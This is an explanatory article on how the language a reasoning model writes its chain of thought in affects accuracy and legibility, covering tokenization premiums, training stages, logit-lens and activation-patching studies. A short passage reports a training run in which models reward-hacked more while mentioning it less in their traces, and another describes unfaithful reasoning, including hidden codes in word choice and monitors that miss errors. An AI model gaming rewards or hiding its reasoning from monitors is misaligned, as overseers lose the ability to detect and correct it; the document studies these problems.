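# How the language a model reasons in affects its performance and legibility

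## What it means for a model to reason in a language

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work on a problem in writing before it answers. The text it writes while working is its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. The language of the trace, called the reasoning language, can differ from the language of the question or the answer. It affects how often the answer is right and who can follow the work. A further question is whether a model that writes in Swahili or Chinese does its internal computation in something closer to English.

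### Tokens, layers and internal states

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words, single characters or bytes. Llama-2, an open family of models that Meta released in 2023, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, set out how it gets from one token to the next. The model looks up a vector for each token, a list of 4,096 numbers in the smallest version and 8,192 in the largest. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in the smallest version and 80 in the largest. Each layer adds a correction to a token's vector, and computes that correction from the vectors of the same token and all earlier ones. Writing h(i, j) for the vector at token i after layer j:

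h(i, j) = h(i, j − 1) + f_j( h(1, j − 1), …, h(i, j − 1) )

These vectors are the model's internal states. After the last layer, the model multiplies the state of the latest token by a matrix with one row per vocabulary token. That gives a score z(t) for every token t, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(next token is t) = exp(z(t)) / [sum of exp(z(s)) over all tokens s]

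The software picks a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the computation again.

A language model takes in and produces words, but its internal states are vectors. These vectors have the same length at every layer, so a researcher can take the model's final step, which turns a vector into word probabilities, and apply it to an earlier layer to see which words score highest there. This technique is called the logit lens. Once the model writes a token in its reasoning trace, that token becomes input to everything it computes afterwards. In a long problem, the trace holds the intermediate results, so changing the reasoning language changes the input to later steps.

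### One question, four languages

Suppose someone asks in Swahili: *Amina ana maembe 12. Anampa Juma maembe 5. Amebaki na maembe mangapi?* (Amina has 12 mangoes. She gives Juma 5. How many does she have left?) The model might write its trace in English, "12 − 5 = 7, so she has seven left", and then answer in Swahili, *Amebaki na maembe saba*. Just before it writes *saba*, its middle layers might hold a state that decodes most readily as the English word "seven". English would then be the latent language, which is the language whose words the intermediate states most resemble. The latent language could be English even if the model had written the whole trace in Swahili.

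For this question, a reasoning trace in Swahili would be native reasoning, and one in English would be English-pivoted reasoning. Both terms describe the text the model writes. Wendler and colleagues studied the separate question of whether Llama-2 also uses English as a pivot inside the network, routing its processing of other languages through English.

A model can reason in a language that is neither the language of the question nor the one it was told to think in. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave competition mathematics problems in eleven languages to a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and told it which language to think in. When the question was in Swahili and the model was told to think in Japanese, a language detector classified the reasoning traces as 54% English, 25% Japanese and 12% Chinese. With other language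 combinations too, when the model did not reason in the requested language, it mostly used English or Chinese.

Evidence about one of the four languages is weak evidence about the others, because each observation comes from a different point in the model's processing. A Swahili trace shows that the last layers favoured Swahili tokens, but the middle layers could still lie near English. Finding "seven" in the middle layers does not show that the model would do better if it also wrote in English. Accuracy is also hard to interpret. If a model gets more problems wrong when it has to write in Swahili, its internal computation may depend on English, or the model may have had little practice at writing Swahili traces or have run out of tokens before it finished.

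### How training shapes the trace

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token of an enormous body of text. English made up 89.7% of Llama-2's pretraining text, German 0.17% and Chinese 0.13%. Because the corpus held two trillion tokens, even the German share came to 3.4 billion. Languages with a lot of text in the training data are called high-resource, and those with little are called low-resource. The difference is one of degree, but most languages are clearly low-resource. *The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a six-level classification that puts 88% of the world's languages in the lowest level.

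Developers then fine-tune the model on example traces, which it learns to reproduce token by token. They also train it on human preferences, using rewards from a second model, the reward model, which learns from comparisons between answers to score the ones people prefer more highly. The stage that turned language models into reasoning models is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where an automatic check of the final answer supplies the reward. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a model asked for the sum of the primes below 20. A short program extracts the number from the end of the response, compares it with 77 and returns a reward of 1 if they match. Because the program checks only that number, the response would earn the same reward if its working were in Swahili or a mixture of Swahili and Chinese.

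*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that was pretrained on text especially rich in English and Chinese and then went straight to reinforcement learning. It was rewarded for giving a correct answer and for putting its reasoning and answer between the right tags. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning.

That does not leave the wording alone, however. For each question the method samples 16 attempts and gives attempt i an advantage:

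A(i) = (r(i) − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Suppose four attempts are right, twelve are wrong, and all are tagged correctly. The right ones get an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. The update then raises the probability of each right attempt as a whole, including its reasoning trace. If three of the four right attempts happened to switch into Chinese halfway, and few of the wrong ones did, switching becomes more probable whether or not it helped. A penalty for diverging from a recent copy of the model counteracts this drift, but its weight was only 0.001. R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and tended to mix languages.

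For the released model, R1, the company added stages that act on the wording directly. It collected thousands of R1-Zero's correct traces, had human annotators rewrite some in a conversational style, and used another model to rewrite more and to translate the reasoning into the language of the question. It fine-tuned the model on these traces, then applied reinforcement learning with a language consistency reward equal to the share of words in the trace that belong to the target language. A second round of fine-tuning used about 600,000 reasoning examples, after the company had filtered out traces that mixed languages. The last stage combined the answer check and the language reward with preference training for helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness reward depended only on the final summary, "minimizing interference with the underlying reasoning process", while the harmlessness reward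 also covered the trace.

| Training signal | What it depends on | Pressure on the wording of the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Every token of general text | None yet, but it sets which languages the model writes well |
| Fine-tuning on example traces | Every token of the examples | Direct |
| RLVR | The final answer and the tags | Indirect, through whatever wording accompanies right answers |
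| Language consistency reward | The share of trace words in the target language | Direct, on language only |
| Helpfulness preferences (R1) | The final summary | Indirect |
| Harmlessness preferences (R1) | The trace and the summary | Direct |

Direct training pressure on a model's reasoning trace can change what the model writes without a matching change in what it does. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon on a small experimental run in which training pressure reached the trace. Talk of reward hacking (gaming the grader instead of doing the task) fell by 61%, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the trace didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

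### Why the same sentence costs more in some languages

Most tokenizers build their vocabulary with byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most common adjacent pair in a sample of text into a new token until the vocabulary is full. Churchill and Skiena (2026) explain in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* that English dominates the sample, so common English words become single tokens, while words in languages with less text, especially those in non-Latin scripts, stay split into several tokens.

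The same sentence can take several times as many tokens in one language as in another. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Removable and Irreducible*, ran 1,012 professionally translated sentences through a tokenizer from OpenAI's GPT-4 generation. Spanish took 1.54 times as many tokens as English, Hindi 4.76 times and Telugu 8.29 times. They also used compression to estimate how much information each version carried, and found that the Indian languages came within 6% of English. Telugu's high token count therefore comes from how the tokenizer splits the text, and a better vocabulary can remove most of the excess. On a newer OpenAI tokenizer, Telugu took 1.93 times as many tokens as English. Even well-resourced languages still take more tokens than English; for French, the excess is 31% to 58% in current tokenizers, according to *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026).

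Under a fixed token limit, a model has less room to reason in a language that needs more tokens. Roy, Roy and Patel (2026) calculate in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* that, at the 1.56 ratio of GPT-4o's tokenizer, a 128,000-token window filled with Bengali holds only as much content as about 82,000 tokens of English. Reasoning models are sensitive to such limits. When DeepSeek raised the cap on R1-Zero's responses from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens during training, accuracy and response length both jumped. At Telugu's newer ratio, the lower cap would hold as much content as 17,000 tokens of English, and at the older ratio about 4,000. The loss for a mathematical trace is probably smaller than these figures suggest, since digits and equations take about the same number of tokens whatever language surrounds them.

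It is harder to say how much the extra tokens themselves lower accuracy. Lundin and colleagues tested ten models on multiple-choice questions in five subjects and 16 African languages, including Swahili, and compared accuracy with the number of tokens per word. More tokens per word went with lower accuracy in all 50 combinations of model and subject, but only 12 of the 50 trends remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Languages that need many tokens per word also have little training text, and the study could not separate the two effects. They could also be confused in any comparison of Swahili and English traces under the same token cap.

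### Legibility, faithfulness and monitorability

Legibility is how easily a reader can follow a trace, so it depends on the reader. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores it from 0 to 4 for a human with the same language abilities as the person who wrote the prompt. A trace in a different language from the prompt gets 0, the same score as gibberish. The English trace about Amina's mangoes would therefore get 0, though most AI monitors would read it easily. It could still get the top score on the paper's separate coverage scale, which measures whether the trace, once translated, contains all the necessary steps.

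A trace is faithful to the extent that it reflects the computation that produced the answer. A legible trace can still be unfaithful. Suppose the Swahili prompt wrongly adds that Amina's teacher got 8, and the model answers 8 after a clear trace that miscounts the mangoes and never mentions the teacher. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, class this as post-hoc rationalisation. They describe two other forms of unfaithfulness. In one, the text only gives the model room to compute something the words do not describe. In the other, the choice of words carries a hidden code. No single test detects all three forms. Translating a trace into the user's language might remove the hidden code but would not fix the other two.

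Monitorability is how well an observer can tell what a model is doing from its trace, its actions and other evidence. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) count a behaviour as monitorable only if a monitor detects it more accurately than a simple baseline on fresh cases. They asked three OpenAI models to judge security analyses written by a DeepSeek model, and gave them the code, the trace, the answer and a reference answer. One analysis claimed that null characters inside a string would make a program write past the end of its memory buffer. All three judges accepted the claim, but two human reviewers rejected it because the functions involved all stop at the same null character. Although the judges could read the traces, their verdicts were exactly right in only 42% of 59 cases, while always giving the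 most common verdict would have been right in 53%.

Successful monitoring does not establish faithfulness either. In a second study, Li and colleagues had a monitor identify whether a hint from a supposed authority had changed a model's answer. The monitor classified the cases correctly, but so did a rule that used only the final answer. Seven analyses of the model's internals also failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the effect.

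To say that a model "reasons in English" is therefore to make several claims that need different tests. If its middle layers resemble English, researchers still need to establish whether the model works through English or its states encode meanings that are merely closer to English words, and whether altering those states changes the output. They also need to measure how much accuracy a model loses when its trace has to be in Swahili or in code, and how much of that loss comes from lack of practice or a token cap. It is also unclear whether the language mixing that RLVR produces helps the model or is a by-product of rewarding only answers. Two other open questions are whether further training can recover the accuracy lost when a model reasons in the user's own language, and whether monitors miss more when a trace moves away from ordinary prose.

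## Evidence from decoding a model's middle layers

The idea that models work through English internally comes mostly from the logit lens, which shows what word a model would produce if it stopped at an intermediate layer. The technique, introduced in 2020, requires no extra training, so researchers can apply it to any model whose weights they can download.

### How the logit lens works

Take a prompt of n tokens. A researcher runs the model once and saves the state of the last token after every layer. To decode layer j, they rescale the saved state as the model would rescale its final one and multiply it by the model's output matrix U:

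z_j = U · norm( h(n, j) )

Softmax then turns these scores into a probability P_j(t) for each token t. At the last layer, these probabilities are the model's actual prediction, while at an earlier layer they are what the model would predict if the later layers added nothing.

Wendler and colleagues illustrate the method with a prompt that lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then gives a fifth, *fleur*, and stops at the opening quotation mark of its translation. The smallest Llama-2 model correctly continues with 花, but the top word decoded from its middle layers is "flower", even though the prompt contains no English.

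To follow this from layer to layer, they added up the probability of every token that could begin the right word in each language:

P_j(English) = sum of P_j(t) over tokens t that can begin "flower"

P_j(Chinese) = sum of P_j(t) over tokens t that can begin "花"

The two figures need not add up to 1, since most of the probability can go to unrelated tokens, as it does in the early layers.

### English in the middle layers of Llama-2

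Wendler and colleagues knew of no empirical test of the pivot idea before their 2024 study. They chose Llama-2 because it works in other languages even though its training text is overwhelmingly English, and they tested versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They had it translate a word, repeat a word, or supply the word missing from a definition, such as "A '___' is used to play sports like soccer and basketball".

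Many tokens belong to several languages ("an" is a word in English, French and German), so a decoded token often can't be assigned to one of them. To avoid this, Wendler and colleagues searched the vocabulary for single-token Chinese words whose English translation is also a single token. They then translated these into German, French and Russian and dropped any word that began with the same token as its English counterpart. That left 139 Chinese words, 115 Russian, 104 German and 56 French.

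When the largest model translated into Chinese, its 80 layers fell into three phases. Through layer 40, the decoded distribution was close to uniform, and neither the Chinese word nor the English one had noticeable probability. Entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, was about 14 bits, compared with about 15 for a uniform distribution over the whole vocabulary. From layer 41 to layer 70, entropy dropped to 1 or 2 bits and the English word dominated. The Chinese word dominated only in the last ten layers.

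The smaller versions and Mistral-7B, a model from a different developer, showed the same order. Translation into Estonian also showed it, although Estonian is so rare in the training data that only one of 99 Estonian test words had its own token. The only exception among the main languages was repeating a Chinese word, where Chinese rose alongside English or ahead of it.

### Why "flower" may not mean English

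The obvious reading is that Llama-2 translates *fleur* into English and then translates "flower" into Chinese. Wendler and colleagues reject it because of how the middle states are oriented. If the model had reached English and then started again from there, a middle state should look like the state of a model about to write "flower". They measured this with a quantity they call token energy:

E(h)² = [mean of cos²(h, u_t) over all tokens t] / [mean of cos²(u_s, u_t) over all pairs of tokens]

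Here u_t is the row of the output matrix for token t. When the token energy E is low, most of the state points in directions that have no effect on the scores for the next token. Token energy stayed around 20% until layer 70, throughout the English phase, and rose to about 30% only when Chinese replaced English.

Their explanation is that the middle layers work in a concept space. A state there encodes the idea of a flower, the context, and the fact that the answer must be in Chinese. Words for "flower" in every language lie fairly near that state, and the English word lies nearest because the training data contained so much English. On this view, English is a pivot only in a loose sense, because the model works with concepts that are biased towards English.

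The lens can show mostly English even when a state lies reasonably close to both an English word and its equivalent in another language, because the ratio of two words' probabilities is the exponential of the difference between their scores. If "flower" scores 12 and 花 scores 9, "flower" comes out about 20 times as probable. If there were no other candidates, the lens would show 95% English.

The energy argument shows that much of a middle state is irrelevant to the next token, but it doesn't show that this part is free of language. It could still encode a lot of English grammar. Wendler and colleagues say they have little understanding of how the space is structured.

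### Whole sentences, and which words pass through English

A single word produced after four worked examples is not typical of what models write. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) had four models continue open-ended prompts in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, generating 720 sentences with each model. Given *Le bateau naviguait en douceur sur l'* ("The boat sailed smoothly on the"), Llama-3.1-70B wrote about the calm water of the lake and the sun. Its middle layers decoded to English for *eau* (water), *lac* (lake) and *soleil* (sun), but not for *du* (of the) or *le* (the).

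To count such cases, the researchers decoded the layers behind each generated word and collected the English words that appeared. GPT-4o then picked the closest match to the generated word and graded it from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (an exact translation). The researchers counted a word as having gone through English if the grade was 4 or 5. They checked 100 of GPT-4o's judgements by hand.

Nouns and verbs often passed the test. Prepositions, determiners and conjunctions rarely did in Llama-3.1 and Aya-23, a model trained on 23 languages. The overall share depended heavily on the model. In Mandarin, it was 0.71 for Gemma-2-27B, 0.69 for Mixtral-8x22B, 0.55 for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.41 for Aya-23-35B. The Mandarin figures are the most trustworthy because no Chinese word is spelled like its English translation. Dutch shares words such as "water", "film" and "bus" with English, so a match on one of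 them doesn't show which language the decoded word is in.

Gemma-2, which officially supports only English, is at the top of that list, and Aya is at the bottom. Training on more languages may therefore reduce the share of English in a model's middle layers. Schut and colleagues suggest that size also matters because larger models have room for more language-specific states. Size can't fully explain the differences, since Aya has half as many parameters as Llama-3.1 but a lower share of English. It's hard to conclude more from only four models that differ in many other ways.

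The difference between nouns and grammar words may also depend on the task. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) tracks only English grammar words, such as "the" and "of", while a model translates from English into Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian. Their share of the decoded probability was about 1% at layer 16, peaked at 47% at layer 22 and fell to 3% by layer 33. English grammar words can therefore dominate a middle layer, although the prompt itself contained English, which could account for much of the effect. When the target was Russian, the share of Cyrillic letters stayed at 5–10% until layer 23, then climbed to 97% by layer 33.

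Schut and colleagues think their results count against Wendler's concept space. They believe the model chooses content words in a space centred on English and handles grammar words in the language of the text. They offer two ways to reconcile the findings. A model might encode a concept in a shared form without using that form to generate text, or the tasks might differ too much to compare, since a translation prompt has one right answer and an open sentence has many continuations.

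The lens results can't settle this disagreement, because both accounts predict "flower" in the middle layers. A concept space that leans towards English would also explain why nouns pass through English more than *du* does, because every language has a word for what *lac* names, while *du* mostly has a grammatical role within French. Schut and colleagues make a better argument from a different experiment, in which steering vectors made from English text changed a model's output more effectively than vectors made from text in the output language.

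### Models trained on other languages

If English shows up in the middle layers because of the training data, changing the data should change the latent language. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested this with three models of 13 billion parameters. Only 0.10% of Llama-2's training data was Japanese. Swallow is Llama-2 with further training on 100 billion tokens, 90% of them Japanese. LLM-jp was trained from scratch on equal parts English and Japanese.

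The researchers tested 166 words in English, French, Japanese and Chinese, choosing words whose Japanese and Chinese forms are written differently, such as 原則 and 原则 ("principle"). Most of these words take several tokens, so they decoded one token at a time, feeding in the correct preceding tokens, and multiplied the tokens' probabilities at each layer.

When the answer had to be in Japanese, Llama-2's middle layers still showed English, Swallow's showed both languages, and LLM-jp's showed mostly Japanese, with almost no English on the repetition and fill-in tasks. LLM-jp's middle layers favoured Japanese when it had to answer in Chinese and English when it had to answer in French, so the latent language was whichever of its two main languages was closer to the target. Swallow fit this pattern less well. It leaned towards English for both targets, and in translation between French and Chinese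 it showed more Japanese when translating into French, which Zhong and colleagues could not explain.

Some of the contrast between the models may come from their vocabularies. Llama-2 splits many Japanese characters into bytes, while LLM-jp has a vocabulary about three times as large. When a word is split into several tokens, its probability is the product of their probabilities, which is usually smaller than the probability of a single token. This puts Japanese at a greater disadvantage in Llama-2 than in LLM-jp.

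Zhong and colleagues also asked, in Japanese, which month the new school term starts in Japan. The answer is April. In Llama-2's middle layers, "nine" (for September, when American schools start) was the more likely answer, and April appeared only in the later layers. The wrong answer appeared at a single layer in Swallow and not at all in LLM-jp. This is only one question, but it suggests that a lean towards English could bring in American facts as well as English words.

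English still appears in the middle layers of a model trained on a more balanced mix of languages. In *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025) decoded the 8-billion-parameter Aya-23 on 54 translation tasks and compared it with a Llama 3.1 of the same size and a Llama-2 adapted to Chinese. When translating from English to Chinese, Llama 3.1 showed English almost to the end, and the Chinese-adapted model showed Chinese through most of its layers. Aya-23 had several languages active at once between layers 20 and 27. English was the strongest, but they also included Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target language.

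### Does a steady latent language help?

A model might do better when it sticks to one latent language. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) tested this by trying to make models stray from one. It used fill-in-the-blank questions on translation and on geography and culture, padded with passages about the culture and history of Japan or of the English- or Chinese-speaking world. The padding was in English, Japanese or Chinese and took up between 20% and 100% of the longest input the model accepts. The three models were Gemma 3, trained mainly on English text, Qwen2.5, trained mainly on Chinese, and LLM-jp-3, trained mainly on Japanese.

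They then scored how unsteady each latent language v was over the second half of the layers:

Score(v) = [sum of w(l) × KL(l, l + 1)] / [sum of w(l)], where w(l) = P(l, v) + P(l + 1, v)

P(l, v) is the probability of language v at layer l, and KL(l, l + 1) measures how much the decoded distribution changes from one layer to the next. Both sums include only the steps after which a language other than v is the most probable. The model's overall score is its lowest score for any candidate language, and a lower score means a steadier model. If steadiness improves accuracy, accuracy should fall as the score rises, with a correlation near −1.

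On English culture questions with English padding, the correlation was −0.97 for LLM-jp-3 and +0.98 for Gemma 3. The researchers conclude that good performance doesn't always require a consistent latent language.

The evidence for this claim is thin, though the claim may be right. Each correlation rests on five points, one per level of padding. Gemma 3's scores on the English questions all lay between 0.02 and 0.03, so its correlation of +0.98 reflects tiny differences. Qwen2.5 answered almost none of the Japanese culture questions correctly at any level of padding, leaving too little variation in accuracy to measure a correlation. Padding can also lower accuracy just by making the question harder to find. At most, these results support the conclusion that nobody has yet found a stable link between latent language and accuracy.

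### Answers that form before the trace is finished

None of these tasks requires a model to work through a problem. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines how early the right answer is available inside reasoning models when they work on mathematics in 11 languages. The study used three smaller models, of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. The problems were 250 grade-school questions from a translated set, MGSM, and competition questions from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME).

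Liu and colleagues first had the model write a full trace, using a short prefix to keep it in the language of the question. They then cut the trace off after some fraction r of its sentences and made the model answer at once. Let a(r) be the share of problems it gets right at that point, and g(r) the share of those for which the right answer already stands in the visible part of the trace. Their latent reasoning score counts only the correct answers that the model could not have copied:

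LRS = integral from r = 0 to r = 1 of a(r) × (1 − g(r)) dr

If the model solves 60% of problems after seeing 30% of the trace, and the answer is already written in that part of the trace in a quarter of those cases, the 30% point contributes 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45.

| Question language | MGSM, 7B | MGSM, 14B | MGSM, 32B | AIME, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| German | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.03 |
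| Chinese | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Japanese | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| Telugu | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Swahili | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

On the easy problems, the answer often forms well before the model writes it. In English, French and Chinese, the models solved about 20% of these problems on the first attempt without a written trace. Scores are much lower in Swahili and Telugu, and larger models only partly narrow that gap. On competition problems, scores are close to zero in every language, so the written trace seems to contribute to the answer there.

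The score can be low even when a model is accurate. Nemotron-32B, a reasoning model built on the same base, scored only 0.11 in English on MGSM, although it was more accurate than the others. It tended to write the answer in the first fifth of the trace and then keep checking, so most of its correct answers didn't count toward the score.

Some of the early answers are also memorized. Liu and colleagues changed one number in each question that a model had solved without a reasoning trace. Without a trace, the 32-billion-parameter model still gave the old answer to 32% of the English questions, 37% of the Swahili and 47% of the Japanese. These figures are upper limits on memorization, because they count a question if any of ten attempts matched the old answer, and about a tenth of the edits didn't change the correct answer.

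The logit lens gives the rank of the correct answer at each layer, and the curves of this rank had nearly the same shape in all 11 languages. This is good evidence that the answer emerges at similar layers whatever the language. The curves can't be used to identify a latent language, though, because the answers are numerals, which look the same in all 11.

Liu and colleagues compared the model's states on each question with its states on the English version. The states for German, Chinese and Russian were closer to the English ones than those for Japanese or Telugu were. German states were nearly as close when the model got the problem wrong, so the similarity isn't just a by-product of reaching the same answer. They interpret this as a reasoning pathway centred on English. If so, the model uses it least for Swahili and Telugu, the languages for which going through English would help most.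 The pattern fits better with a shared pathway that the model has learned to use for high-resource languages than with a model that translates everything into English first.

### How far to trust the readings

The logit lens can return only tokens in the model's vocabulary, even when a state represents something that no token expresses. A word that the tokenizer splits into pieces can't appear whole, which favours English. In Wendler and colleagues' repetition task, all of the Chinese words had their own token, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian, and the English detour was weakest in Chinese. They conclude that a language with its own tokens may need the detour less. Their tally for "flower" also includes tokens such as "f" and "fl", which could begin many other words.

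Shared spelling causes errors in the other direction. Schut and colleagues used an English dictionary to filter the decoded tokens. In three of the five worked examples they gave GPT-4o, the filtered list contains "van", which is also the Dutch word for "of". Because Japanese and Chinese share so many characters, *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) distinguishes only English from non-English tokens. As a partial remedy, *LinguaMap* (2026) describes joining the decoded pieces into whole words before running a language detector.

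A deeper problem is that the model was never trained to have its middle layers decoded this way. The output matrix fits the last layer, and earlier layers may store the same information in a different form. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) uses the logit lens only on the last ten layers for this reason. The tuned lens tries to fix the mismatch by learning a correction for each layer that brings the decoded result as close as possible to the model's final prediction. Wendler and colleagues deliberately avoided the tuned lens because a correction trained to predict 花 would learn to turn "flower" into 花, erasing the English word they were looking for.

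In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) measured how much the choice of method matters by applying three to the same states: the logit lens, the tuned lens, and a geometric method. The geometric method learns where each language's states cluster at each layer, then finds the cluster that best fits a new state. On exam questions in ten languages, none of them English, the logit lens found far more English than the other two methods. In Llama-3.1, the later middle layers looked strongly English when decoded, while the geometric method placed the same states mainly with the language of the question. In two models that they followed through pretraining, the decoding and geometric methods seldom agreed on the top language at any stage.

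Nobody knows the true latent language of any state, so Bayazit and colleagues can't tell which method is right. The geometric method learns its clusters from text in each language, which makes it sensitive to whatever the state retains of the input, while the tuned lens is biased towards the output. A state can therefore fall in the French cluster and still decode as the English word "flower". The comparison between models is more reliable. With the same decoding method on translation prompts, Llama-2 showed the most English, Aya-23 less, and Apertus, a more multilingual model, the least. That matches what Schut and colleagues found, so the claim that training on more languages weakens the English signal looks safer than any particular percentage.

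There is little lens evidence so far from models writing long traces. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* compares three reasoning models (Qwen-3, a version of Swallow, and CAT-Thinking) on science, mathematics and programming problems, with 30 to 50 prompts per set. Qwen-3 shifted towards English at an earlier layer than the others. Swallow and CAT-Thinking had similar curves through most of their layers and differed only in the last few, where Swallow shifted towards English tokens and CAT-Thinking towards non-English ones. If this pattern is general, two models could process a problem in much the same way in their middle layers and still write their traces in different languages. But a lens only measures which words an internal state resembles, so these results don't establish whether later layers use that resemblance.

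## Evidence from changing a model's internal states

To test whether a model uses an internal state, researchers change part of the state and check whether the model writes a different word. If it does, that part affected the output. The logit lens can't show this, because a middle state can decode as "flower" without the later layers using its resemblance to that word.

Schut and colleagues set out three hypotheses that such experiments can test. A model might work in a space centred on English (or whatever language dominates its training data), in a space that belongs to no language, or in a separate space for each input language. Each hypothesis predicts a different result when researchers take internal states from one language and insert them into another. If the spaces are separate, a state from a German prompt should be useless in a French one. If the space is neutral, states from every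 language should work about equally well. If the space is centred on English, states from English should work best, even when the model is reading and writing French.

### Moving a concept between prompts

In activation patching, researchers run a model on a source prompt S and a target prompt T, and copy a state from the first run into the second:

h(i, j) in T ← h(k, j) in S

Here j is the layer, and i and k are token positions. The layers after j compute their outputs from the borrowed state. If the output shifts towards what the source prompt called for, the borrowed state held that information in a form the model could use.

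In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) applied this to the smallest Llama-2, which has 32 layers. In one pair of prompts, the first asked for the Italian translation of the German word for "book" (*libro*), and the second asked for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon" (柠檬). They copied the state of the last token from the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time, and repeated this for 200 pairs.

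| Layer patched | Favoured output | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 | Lemon, in Chinese |
| 12–16 | *limone* | Lemon, in Italian |
| 17–31 | *libro* | Book, in Italian |

The model outputs *limone*, which is not the correct answer to either prompt, because by layer 12 the borrowed state already specifies Italian as the output language but doesn't yet contain the concept. The later layers therefore take "lemon" from the prompt they are running on. By layer 17, the borrowed state contains both. This suggests that Llama-2 determines the output language before the concept, and that a borrowed state can change the language without changing the concept. The order may depend on the task, since Dumas and colleagues note that Fierro and colleagues found the reverse in factual recall.

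This result still leaves two possibilities. The model might represent the concept independently of any language, or it might hold something like "French lemon" and have a dedicated procedure for turning French words into Chinese ones. To separate these, the researchers took prompts for "book" with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian as the input languages, and averaged the states at the last token of the word to be translated. If each state is the sum of a concept part c and a language part l, then

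average state = c(book) + average of the five l's

and the concept survives intact. If concept and language are inseparable, the average is a muddle that no French-to-Chinese procedure could handle.

Inserting the average into the lemon prompt made the Chinese word for "book" more probable than inserting a state from a single language did. Averaging over several prompts with the same pair of languages brought no such gain, so the benefit came from combining languages. Five other models, including Aya-23 and the largest Llama-2, showed the same improvement. When given the averaged state in place of a word, Llama-2 also wrote a dictionary definition of the concept that was about as good as the one it wrote for the word itself.

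This is strong evidence against separate spaces, at least for the simple, mostly concrete words in the experiment. Dumas and colleagues did not test words like *Waldeinsamkeit*, German for the feeling of being alone in the woods, which have no ready equivalent in other languages. The experiment also can't show whether the shared space is neutral or centred on English. If the model had converted all five input words into something close to the English "book", the five states would still have a part in common, and averaging them would work just as well.

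### Steering with vectors from another language

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's states while it writes. To make one for love, they can subtract the state for one word from the state for its opposite, then add the difference at some strength γ:

v = h(love) − h(hate)

h ← h + γ v

The subtraction removes much of what the two words have in common, such as being English words for emotions. If the model uses the remaining direction, adding it should push the text towards love, even when the text is in French.

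Schut and colleagues built such vectors for 72 words in English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, using ten sentences per word in each language. They added a topic vector and a second vector for the desired output language while four models continued open-ended prompts. They counted an attempt as successful if the output contained the target word and wasn't incoherent or stuttering. The English vectors generally worked best. For example, a vector from English sentences about animals was more effective at steering a French sentence towards animals than one from French sentences.

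They argue that in a universal space all the vectors should have worked equally well. That follows only if the vectors all measure the topic equally well. A model has seen far more English than Dutch, so it may form a cleaner state for "animal" than for *dier*. English words also take fewer tokens. Mixtral's tokenizer splits the test words into an average of 1.3 tokens in English and 3.5 in Mandarin, which spreads a Mandarin word's meaning over more positions. So an English vector could be a less noisy estimate of a direction all the languages share. The averaging result from Dumas and colleagues makes this plausible, because averaging would hardly help if each single-language state were already clean.

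The vectors for the same word in different languages pointed in similar directions, though each also had a component specific to its language. The advantage of English vectors may be modest. Schut and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Wu and colleagues in which English vectors did about as well as vectors from the target language, or slightly better.

In another experiment, they mixed the states for the same fact in two languages. They took the prompt "The capital of Canada is" and its Dutch equivalent, and blended the two states in proportion α. If each state is a fact plus a language, the blend is

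α h(Dutch) + (1 − α) h(English) = Ottawa + α (Dutch part) + (1 − α) (English part)

so the answer should remain Ottawa for any α. Accuracy on the blends generally fell between the accuracies for the two languages, and only the language of the answer changed. The models tended to answer in English, which Schut and colleagues read as further evidence for an English-centred space. But a model could store the fact in a neutral form and still have a bias towards English when it turns the fact into a word.

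### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Patching and steering move whole states or broad directions. A sparse autoencoder allows finer edits. It is a small network that researchers train to rewrite each state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_F d_F

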